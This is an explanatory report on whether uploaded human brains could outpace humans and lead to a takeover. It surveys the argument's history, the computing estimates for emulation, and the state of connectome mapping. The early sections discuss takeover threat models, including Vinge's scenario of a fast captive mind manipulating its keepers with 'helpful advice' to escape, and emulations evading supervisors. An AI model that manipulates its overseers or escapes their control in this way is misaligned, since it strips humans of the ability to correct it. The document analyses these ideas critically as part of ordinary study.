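# Would uploading human brains let minds outpace human understanding and lead to a machine takeover?

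## The argument and where it came from

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into software. An emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. Uploading means emulating a particular person from a scan of their brain. Nobody has yet done this for a human, or even a mouse. A small number of writers have nonetheless taken the prospect seriously for decades, and some warn that minds running as software would think faster than people, multiply and improve themselves until ordinary humans could neither follow events nor control them.

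Uploading a human brain would mean copying a network of cells. The brain has on the order of a hundred billion neurons, cells that collect signals from one another and fire a brief electrical pulse when enough arrive. The pulses act at synapses, the junctions between neurons, and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses. It learns and remembers because experience makes lasting changes to its synapses and neurons, a process neuroscientists call plasticity.

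A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Complete ones exist for a few small animals, including the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that even a perfect connectome would not show how often a given cell fires or in what pattern. Researchers need recordings from living tissue to learn that.

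### Six premises and four conclusions

Stated as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Computers become powerful enough, and cheap enough, to do what a human brain does.
2. Researchers map a human brain in sufficient detail.
3. The map, run on such a computer, works as a mind: it talks, learns and solves problems as the person did.
4. Whoever runs that mind can speed it up, copy it and improve it, or it can do these things for itself.
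5. Ordinary humans then cannot follow what such minds are doing.
6. Ordinary humans then lose control.

These claims are of very different kinds. Whether anyone can map a brain and run the map is a question for neuroscience and engineering. Once a mind is software, copying it takes almost no effort and no understanding of how it works. Improving it is harder because that does require some understanding. The fourth premise actually combines two or three premises. The last two premises concern people and their institutions, so brain scans provide no direct evidence about them.

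The six premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If someone gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all six being true would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a reader can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Writers tend to treat the conclusion as one event, though it could be four. Emulations *outpace* humans if they get more thinking done in the same time. Pocket calculators have outpaced everyone at long division for half a century, and people can still switch them off. Humans *fail to understand* emulations if they cannot work out, even with plenty of time, what the emulations are doing or why. They could still have control, just as most patients do not understand their surgeons but can refuse the operation. Humans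 *lose control* of an emulation when they can no longer stop or correct it. That might happen in one laboratory while the rest of the world could still shut the emulation down. A *takeover* is an event or process after which humans who have not uploaded can no longer decide or correct the course of the world. It need not involve violence or a plot. A slow transfer of jobs, property and political power would count if people could not reverse it.

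In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) moved from the first of these to something like the last within a paragraph. He wrote that minds greater than ours will speed up progress, and that the result is "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He later argued for part of the step between them, saying that a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly could surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, devise some "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. This is a reason to think that a fast enough mind would escape its keepers, but it gives no reason to think the mind would then run the world.

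### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap that set much of the field's vocabulary, took the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program can stand in for a machine by carrying out the machine's low-level functions. Its strict definition starts with a system whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the first if, given the same inputs and a matching initial state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if its rule of change is also the same, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

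No model of a brain could meet this definition exactly. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which two copies that start in very slightly different states come to behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would do something the original might well have done, though not exactly what the original went on to do.

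Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none.

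Recording more of a person's life would not obviously solve this problem. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience and action contains less than 2 × 10^14 bits. Describing the brain requires specifying the strengths of at least 10^14 synapses and where each one sits among about 10^22 possible connections.

Emulation matters to an argument about control because it gives a reason to expect the right behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a system that only matches past outputs may fail. A simulation that happened to behave well enough would serve the argument just as well. The diary model fails to reproduce this particular diarist, but a language model can be a poor copy of any person and still be a very able worker.

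### The history of the idea

The six premises came from writers with different concerns over several decades, and some of those writers rejected the conclusion. The idea of runaway improvement is older than any serious plan to copy a brain. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described an "explosion" that would follow once a machine could design a better machine, and thought it might end in utopia or in extermination. Good (1965) gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell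 us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes omit this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation of the passage just before it, although he goes on to discuss how to secure a good outcome.

Good briefly considered copying a brain, and estimated that simulating every neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. He placed his hopes in an artificial neural network that would learn as a child does, and believed its designers would first have to understand more about the brain, thought, or both.

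The idea of copying brains has a separate history. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells piece by piece. They credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who wrote in a 1989 report that a complete map of the connections in a human-sized brain was "only a few decades away". A year earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had brought the idea to a wide public with his book *Mind Children*. In its best-known scene, as retold in *Pattern Identity*, a later discussion of uploading, a robot surgeon lays a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on a patient's exposed brain and scans the first few millimetres. Software then gradually takes over from the neurons. Moravec also contributed the idea that machines would succeed humans, foreseeing a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

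Vinge added a warning to the argument in 1993. He complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences: such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the event the Singularity and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished a mind that is merely faster from one that is better, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He began with four routes to superhuman intelligence, none of which was uploading: computers that "wake up", networks, close links between people and machines, and improved biology.

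In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) put copied brains at the centre of the argument. If designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be very hard, he suggested, computers might match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Hanson proposed uploading as a way round this difficulty and compared it to porting, which means moving software to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how the program works. Similarly, someone who could model each small unit of a brain and record how the units connect could run the whole brain without understanding its larger organisation.

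The idea that people could copy a brain without understanding it is the most important in the history of the argument. It removes a huge obstacle, since no theory of intelligence has to come first. It also means that the people who switched on the first emulation might have little idea how it produced its thoughts, even before anyone sped it up or improved it. Hanson expected copying to transform wages and population, but he did not predict a takeover, and he compared fear of an upload revolt to fear that short people might rise tonight and kill the tall.

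Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought these ideas to many more readers and gave them a firmer timetable. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil predicted human-level artificial intelligence by 2030 and relied on estimates of when an entire human brain could run in software. In 2010, Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists thought such estimates were too optimistic.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It turned the proposal into an engineering problem with three steps: scan the brain, interpret the scan, and run the resulting model. It also listed assumptions that experiments could overturn. One is that there is a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, below which the particulars don't affect behaviour. If there is no such level, emulation is infeasible. The workshop deliberately left out social consequences,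 so the roadmap supports the premises about computing, mapping and running a mind, but not those about control.

Chalmers set out the case as a series of premises that philosophers could dispute one by one. He argued that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it, and that if we do, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. He concluded that, absent "defeaters", there will be such intelligence. This is weaker than a forecast because it sets aside disasters, a lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention, which he counts as defeaters. He argued separately for an explosion of intelligence beyond the human level.

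Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists emulation as one of five routes to minds that greatly exceed our own, along with artificial intelligence, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom thought the technologies for emulation could be developed by very roughly the middle of this century, and that having several routes makes it more likely that one will succeed. He also allowed for flawed copies that could do some human work but would be alien in other respects. This possibility matters because uploading is reassuring partly on the assumption that the uploaded minds would be people like us.

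### Why consciousness and personal identity are not premises

The takeover argument does not depend on whether a program can feel anything or whether a copy of a person is that person, though many readers first object on these grounds. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ranks the success criteria for emulation. One criterion is an emulation that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Three others rank near the top: an emulation that can fill a human social role, such as a job; one that has conscious experience; and one that is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that nothing up to and including the social role appears to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption.

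The takeover argument requires only that emulations can fill a person's social role, whether or not they feel anything. Outpacing human researchers and evading human supervisors would both depend on what emulations do. Hanson writes that an upload "must act just as if it feels" because it must act like the original brain.

An emulation need not be a copy of a particular person, either. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma, whose makers start from averages of thousands of volunteers' brain scans. In their story, a small group warns that emulations whose goals conflict with human values would threaten humanity's survival. That warning would apply equally to emulations that, like Emma, are not copies of anyone.

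Functionalists claim that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so silicon with the right organisation would be conscious too. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sides with the functionalists because of a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with perfect working substitutes. The person's behaviour never changes, so consciousness must either vanish when a single tiny part is swapped, fade while the person sincerely reports that nothing is wrong, or remain. Chalmers finds only the last possibility believable.

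If he is wrong, a volunteer whose brain technicians freeze and slice for scanning dies and leaves behind a machine with no inner life, so fewer people ought to volunteer. Deleting an emulation would wrong nobody, and a world that emulations had taken over might contain no experience at all, which would make the takeover worse. But the emulations would still do the same work, at the same speed and in as many copies. John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could duplicate our behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers replies that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they had no minds.

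Roger Penrose raises a more serious objection. He holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, an ordinary program might not act as the person would, and the third premise would be false. Chalmers replies that engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes. This may save his own conclusion, which is about artificial intelligence of any kind, but it helps less with an argument that starts from ordinary computers getting cheaper. Hanson thought it extremely unlikely that the brain uses any such physics.

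Chalmers is unsure whether an upload would be the same person as the original, and would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain. If a scan leaves the original Dave unharmed, there are two candidates, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that Dave is the biological one. It is then hard to see why destroying BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave. The volunteer's survival depends on the answer, but everyone else would be dealing with an upload that has Dave's memories, skills and temper either way. Humans who had not uploaded would lose control of a world run by uploads, even if uploads are the people they came from and one might therefore describe that world as still in human hands.

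## How much computing a human brain needs

The argument's first premise concerns computing power, which engineers usually measure in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. To estimate how many FLOP/s simulating a brain would take, researchers count its neurons and synapses and choose equations to model each. They then multiply these counts by the number of operations the equations require and by how many times per second the computer must solve them.

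### Counting operations

Recent work mostly agrees that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, but estimates of the number of synapses vary more. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 trillion, other estimates use 170 trillion, and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) uses a thousand trillion. The computing needed rises in proportion to the number of synapses, so it is uncertain by a factor of ten even before anyone chooses the equations for the simulation.

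The simplest common model of a neuron, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats the cell as a point with one changing quantity, its voltage. Incoming pulses raise the voltage, which leaks away between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, and so reproduces the shape of the pulse. Modellers can also divide the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that a branch can do some computing before its signals reach the cell body.

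The operation counts in the first three rows below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last two rows assume about 700 operations per compartment, which is within the range they give for Hodgkin-Huxley models.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich (two changing quantities), run coarsely | 10 to 40 | 9 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
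| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | a few hundred to over 1,000 | about 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | about 3,500 | about 3 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, hundreds of compartments | 100,000 or more | about 10^19 or more |

Zanichelli and colleagues work with two reference models of a whole brain. The simple one joins integrate-and-fire neurons by synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The elaborate one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and its synapses grow briefly stronger or weaker with repeated use. A computer typically updates such models every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. For the elaborate model, the published total implies roughly eight operations each time a synapse is updated:

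1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The neurons add only 3 × 10^17, about 2 per cent. Switching to the simplest point models of neurons while keeping these synapses would therefore barely reduce the computing needed. The neurons need as much computing as the synapses only when each cell is modelled with hundreds of compartments.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could supply about half of the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s that the brain model needs. On its general-purpose circuits, an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision, so 100,000 of them supply 6.7 × 10^18. Zanichelli and colleagues thought the full amount was within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which at the time had 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak above 10^20. But the chips approach that peak only when they multiply dense tables of numbers,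 as language models require, and a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. A rich company could make up the shortfall by buying more chips.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, with storage requirements that varied by a factor of about two trillion. The range is wide because researchers don't know which biological details affect behaviour, and better computers won't narrow it. A figure near the bottom might be enough if a coarse description of electrical activity captures everything that matters, but the requirement is closer to the top if behaviour depends on how molecules are arranged inside each cell.

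Nobody expects to simulate a brain atom by atom. Simulations that track every atom usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and reach a few microseconds on the best hardware, while a channel in a neuron's membrane can take milliseconds or longer to open. But a model could be far more detailed than one with five compartments without tracking atoms. Zanichelli and colleagues say that their elaborate model, which cannot form new long-term memories, is not an upper bound on the computing needed.

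Some recent evidence favours the models that need more computing. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found remarkable computing power in single human neurons compared with those of rodents, due to their sprawling branches and highly reactive synapses. This counts against modelling a human neuron as a single point, but it doesn't establish how many compartments would be enough.

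The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was 10^15 FLOP/s, about 14,000 times below the elaborate model's total. But he was estimating how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, whether or not that software worked the way the brain does. The gap may be a rough measure of how much extra computing it takes to copy a brain without understanding it. Someone copying a brain without a theory of intelligence, as Hanson had in mind, cannot tell which synapses or details are dispensable and so has to simulate them all.

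The Lifeboat Foundation essay *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* argues that hardware is no longer the obstacle. It says that petascale computers, which perform at least 10^15 operations a second, already exceed the requirements Kurzweil and Moravec estimated, so a wealthy person could run as an upload on an existing machine once neurobiology provides the necessary insights. If Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 is right, existing machines are fast enough. LineShine, the supercomputer in Shenzhen that Feng and colleagues used, has a peak of about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than a hundred times that figure. But Kurzweil's figure is 700 times lower than the elaborate model's, and the hardware question remains open until neurobiology shows which of the two is closer to the truth.

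### Fast chips and slow memory

Even if the elaborate model is detailed enough, peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to whether a machine could run it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write stored numbers, has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years at those rates, arithmetic becomes 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times and links 29 times. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

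Engineers call this the memory wall, and it severely limits brain models because they do so little computation with each number they read. A brain model does only about eight operations with the numbers it fetches to update a synapse, whereas a program multiplying large matrices fetches a number once and uses it many times.

If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, enough for four 32-bit numbers, reading all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. LineShine has 22,680 nodes (a node is roughly one computer in the cluster), and their fastest memory delivers a total of about 1.8 × 10^17 bytes a second. Its memory is therefore too slow by a factor of 150, while its arithmetic is too slow by a factor of five. If a machine with the same number of chips improved at the historical rates, it would close the arithmetic gap in about three years and the memory gap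 in about twenty-one.

Communication between chips is a further problem. A neuron's targets are scattered across the machine, and each time it fires, a signal has to reach all of them. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, identify this traffic as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. In Feng and colleagues' simulation on LineShine, each process sent messages to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message was 357 bytes long. Network links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes, but at 357 bytes they use about 4 per cent of their capacity.

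Feng and colleagues' remedy relies on the time a pulse takes to travel along a nerve fibre. In their model, a pulse reaches its target about 76 time steps after the neuron fires, on average. The software uses that delay to bundle pulses heading the same way and send them ahead while the processors are busy with other work. This made the whole simulation between 59 and 262 per cent faster than it was with standard communication methods.

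Adding nodes brings diminishing returns. When the same team simulated half a brain on 9,216 nodes, they got 93 per cent of the ideal speed-up over a smaller machine. On 18,432 nodes that fell to 71 per cent, because there was too little computation to overlap with the communication between nodes. Even their full-scale run, which scaled better, sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used.

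### Computing only when neurons fire

Most of the work in the calculation above is wasted. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its outgoing synapses receives one pulse in that second, yet the computer updates each synapse 10,000 times. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives. It calculates in one step how far each of the synapse's changing quantities has decayed since the last pulse, then applies the new one.

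Each such event takes more computing than an ordinary update, perhaps 100 operations instead of eight, but there are far fewer of them. At one pulse per second, 170 trillion synapses need about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, some 800 times less than before. Memory traffic falls to around 5 × 10^15 bytes a second, or 3 per cent of what LineShine's fastest memory can deliver. Scattered reads would waste much of that bandwidth, but more than enough would remain.

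The reduction for the whole brain is smaller. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, which makes them hard to convert, so they would probably still need updating 10,000 times a second, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the neurons alone need that much, the total of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s can't fall by more than a factor of about 47. It is therefore hard to see how total requirements could fall by several orders of magnitude, as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. Even so, a 47-fold reduction would bring the total within the peak speed of existing machines.

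The savings from event-driven computing also depend on neurons firing rarely. At ten pulses a second, synapses need ten times as much computing as at one, and in dense, busy networks, keeping track of events can cancel the savings. The technology is also immature. Most software for running brain models on graphics chips lacks event-driven operations. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built from chips designed for event-driven computing, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a seventy-fifth of the neurons in a human brain and less than a thousandth of the synapses.

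Event-driven computing doesn't reduce the memory needed, because a silent synapse must still be stored, ready for the next pulse. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (2.7 × 10^15 bytes), and a model that learned would need more numbers for each synapse, perhaps twice as many. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, has 23,536 processors with 96 gigabytes of fast memory apiece, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). That comes to 2.3 petabytes, not quite enough even for a model that cannot learn. Once event-driven computing has cut the arithmetic enough, the size of the machine depends on how many chips it takes to hold the synapses. That number also determines what an emulation costs to run and how many could exist at once.

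### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. Each second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired thirty times a second. The team updated the neurons every millisecond, a tenth as often as the reference models require.

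In 2025 a group led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated far fewer neurons in far more detail. They ran a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Arkhipov told GeekWire that they modeled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Golosio and colleagues used simple neurons to model 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. Feng and colleagues' 2026 run on LineShine had the most synapses of all.

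| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Seconds to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scale, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | almost 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | up to 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | about 15 |
| Human scale, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not reported |

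The two middle rows show how much more computing a detailed model needs. The mouse and macaque models have nearly the same number of synapses, but the macaque model ran on 32 graphics chips, while the mouse model used 145,728 nodes of Fugaku and still ran at half the speed. Some of that gap is due to differences in hardware and software, but much of it must come from the mouse model's hundreds of compartments per neuron. If computing needs grow in simple proportion, simulating a human brain in the same detail and in real time would take a machine 200,000 to 300,000 times the size of Fugaku. Better software would reduce that, perhaps greatly, but such a simulation would probably still need far more than the 14,000 chips used in the human-scale run.

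Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 chips and about 2.6 trillion connections. They based their estimates for very large machines on a few processes that each built their share of a network without running it. Futurism reported that researchers had demonstrated a network that could run on JUPITER and match the human cortex, without clearly separating what the team had run from what it had projected.

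Human-scale simulations have been run, but a model with as many neurons as a brain is not necessarily a copy of one. Lu and colleagues started from brain scans of one team member. The scans divide the cortex into blocks of about 800,000 neurons each and indicate roughly how strongly the blocks connect; the software fills in the individual connections at random. The model's output closely matched that person's resting brain scans, with a correlation of 0.93. But the team had tuned the model's settings on a network of only 200 million neurons, and found that much larger networks gave highly consistent signals. If a network 430 times smaller passes the same test, passing it is very weak evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons are doing what that person's neurons do.

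Random wiring also makes these models much easier to store than an emulation of a person would be. The chips that Lu and colleagues used had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, less than five bytes per synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the platform does not store information about individual synapses. Feng and colleagues' software can discard the synapses and regenerate them from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires, which in one test cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. This works because the synapses never change and it doesn't matter which particular ones they are. An emulation's synapses would record what one person had learned, so no random seed could regenerate them, and the computer would have to store every one.

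## Mapping a brain down to its synapses

If an emulation's synapses have to hold what one person learned, researchers must first map the synapses in that person's brain. Nobody has mapped a mammal's whole brain this way. The largest brain that researchers have finished mapping is a fruit fly's. They followed much the same procedure that a Cambridge group used on a worm in the 1980s: preserve the tissue, cut it up, photograph it, trace each neuron through the photographs, and correct the mistakes.

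### From tissue to wiring diagram

As the animal dies, technicians flood its brain with chemicals that hold every structure in place, then remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out.

The images have to be extremely fine. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's pulses to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, though *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) allows a few tens of nanometres.

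Electron microscopes easily reach that resolution, but the beam can only pass through a very thin slice or bounce off a surface. Some teams therefore cut the brain into sections. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, researchers cut the brain and nerve cord of a female fly into 7,010 sections, each about 45 nanometres thick, and collected them on a tape for the microscope. Other teams photograph the face of a solid block, shave off a few nanometres with a beam of ions, and repeat. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so at 30 nanometres a section it would yield more than five million slices, each as wide as the brain. No machine can cut slices that wide and thin, so technicians would have to divide the brain into small blocks first.

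Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons. Even rare errors add up, because an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software made a mistake at one image in 10,000, it would trace that whole axon correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. People have to find and fix the errors, which is called proofreading.

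### What the microscopes show and miss

An electron microscope shows the shape of everything, including the sacs of transmitter chemical stored at a synapse, but very little about which molecules are present. Two synapses can look alike but have different receptors, and so differ in how strongly one neuron affects the next. Researchers can infer some of this molecular detail indirectly. For example, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, used software to predict which transmitters a fly's neurons release. Gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells, are only about two nanometres wide and also hard to find with an electron microscope alone.

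Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can show details normally too small for it to resolve. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, and the tissue swells evenly with the gel. After a twentyfold expansion in each direction, a standard light microscope can distinguish structures that were originally 15 or 20 nanometres apart. Fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same tissue that shows the wiring. LICONN, a method published in 2025, resolved details about 20 nanometres across and 50 deep in mouse cortex. Researchers using it could trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy, label gap junctions, and tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones.

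The antibodies reveal only the proteins that researchers choose to look for, and detecting many proteins takes repeated rounds of staining and imaging. Expanding tissue twentyfold in each dimension also multiplies its volume by 8,000, which would turn a human brain into nearly ten cubic metres of gel. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody has attempted expansion near that scale, and that distortion and differences between batches remain unsolved.

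Expansion also makes it possible to barcode neurons. A virus carries genes for a random combination of marker proteins into each neuron, and software can match two fragments of a cell by their markers even if the tissue between them is damaged. Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 34 million possible codes. A human brain has far more neurons than that, but two cells with the same code are a problem only if they also lie close together or connect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about ten million neurons in a human brain would have the same code as a neuron they connect to, which they think compares well with the errors that current tracing software makes.

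Delivering the barcodes is harder than reading them. One of the better viruses, injected into the bloodstream, reaches 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. The neurons must also be alive when the virus arrives, because they have to make the marker proteins themselves. Anyone who wanted to be uploaded this way would need gene therapy throughout the brain before they died.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

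Moravec's robot surgeon scanned a living patient, but no known method could do that at the resolution a connectome needs. Slicing brain tissue kills it, and so does swelling it in a gel. It is hard to find anything that can pass through a whole living head, pick out details 20 nanometres across, and carry the information back out.

Electrons don't penetrate far enough into tissue. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes used to observe neurons in living animals reach only shallow regions, often after surgeons have removed what lies above. X-rays penetrate further and might in theory resolve 10 nanometres in frozen samples, but the dose required damages tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging is harmless, but one of the most powerful scanners resolves only a little under half a millimetre. A cube that size contains about 125 trillion voxels of the size needed for a connectome.

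Ultrasound has a steep trade-off between resolution and depth. At 25 megahertz, its wavelength in tissue is about 60 micrometres. A wavelength of 20 nanometres would require a frequency some 3,000 times higher, and since tissue absorbs sound roughly in proportion to frequency, hardly any would get through. Better versions of today's scanners won't provide a gentler method, though these limits don't prove that one is impossible.

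A dead brain keeps still, so technicians can work on fixed tissue for years and share it among thousands of microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard mapping a mammal's brain as difficult but not physically limited in the way that recording all its activity appears to be. But a destructive scan of a particular person allows only one attempt, so technicians cannot recover a lost section or add a stain that turns out to matter.

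### How far the maps have got

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They combined images of several worms and traced some 300 neurons by hand. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms.

Researchers did not finish mapping the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. Davi Bock's laboratory photographed a female's brain in 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A consortium of 287 researchers, helped by public volunteers, then spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the map, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

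Berg and colleagues published the final version of their map of the male fly on 3 September 2026. It covers the brain with the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still attached, and includes 166,700 neurons (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and proofreading took 44 person-years.

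Even this map is incomplete. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially every neuron they could trace, but only 40 per cent of the connections in the map have both ends on a proofread neuron. The others have at least one end on a loose fragment, usually a small twig that nobody has attached to its cell. The software that detected the synapses also missed about 19 per cent of the real ones, and about 18 per cent of its detections were false. Biologists comparing male and female circuits can tolerate these flaws, because a connection that matters usually consists of several synapses. It is less clear that someone trying to preserve an individual's memories could.

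| Animal | Largest map at synaptic resolution | Neurons in it | How much people have proofread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | whole nervous system | about 300 | all |
| Fruit fly | whole brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | essentially all neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | whole brain | about 140,000 to 180,000 | in progress |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 1/500 of the brain | about 120,000 | about 1,700 neurons |
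| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 1/1,200,000 of the brain | about 16,000 | 104 neurons in the original release |

Zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrates with a finished map. Janelia, the American research campus that also led the work on the male fly, expects proofreading the map of one six-day-old larva to take about 35 person-years. Researchers recorded activity from much of this fish's brain before killing it, so they can compare what its neurons did with how they connect. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) describes a second larva, which has more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. Researchers used light microscopy to label over 40,000 of its neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, which an electron microscope alone would not have shown.

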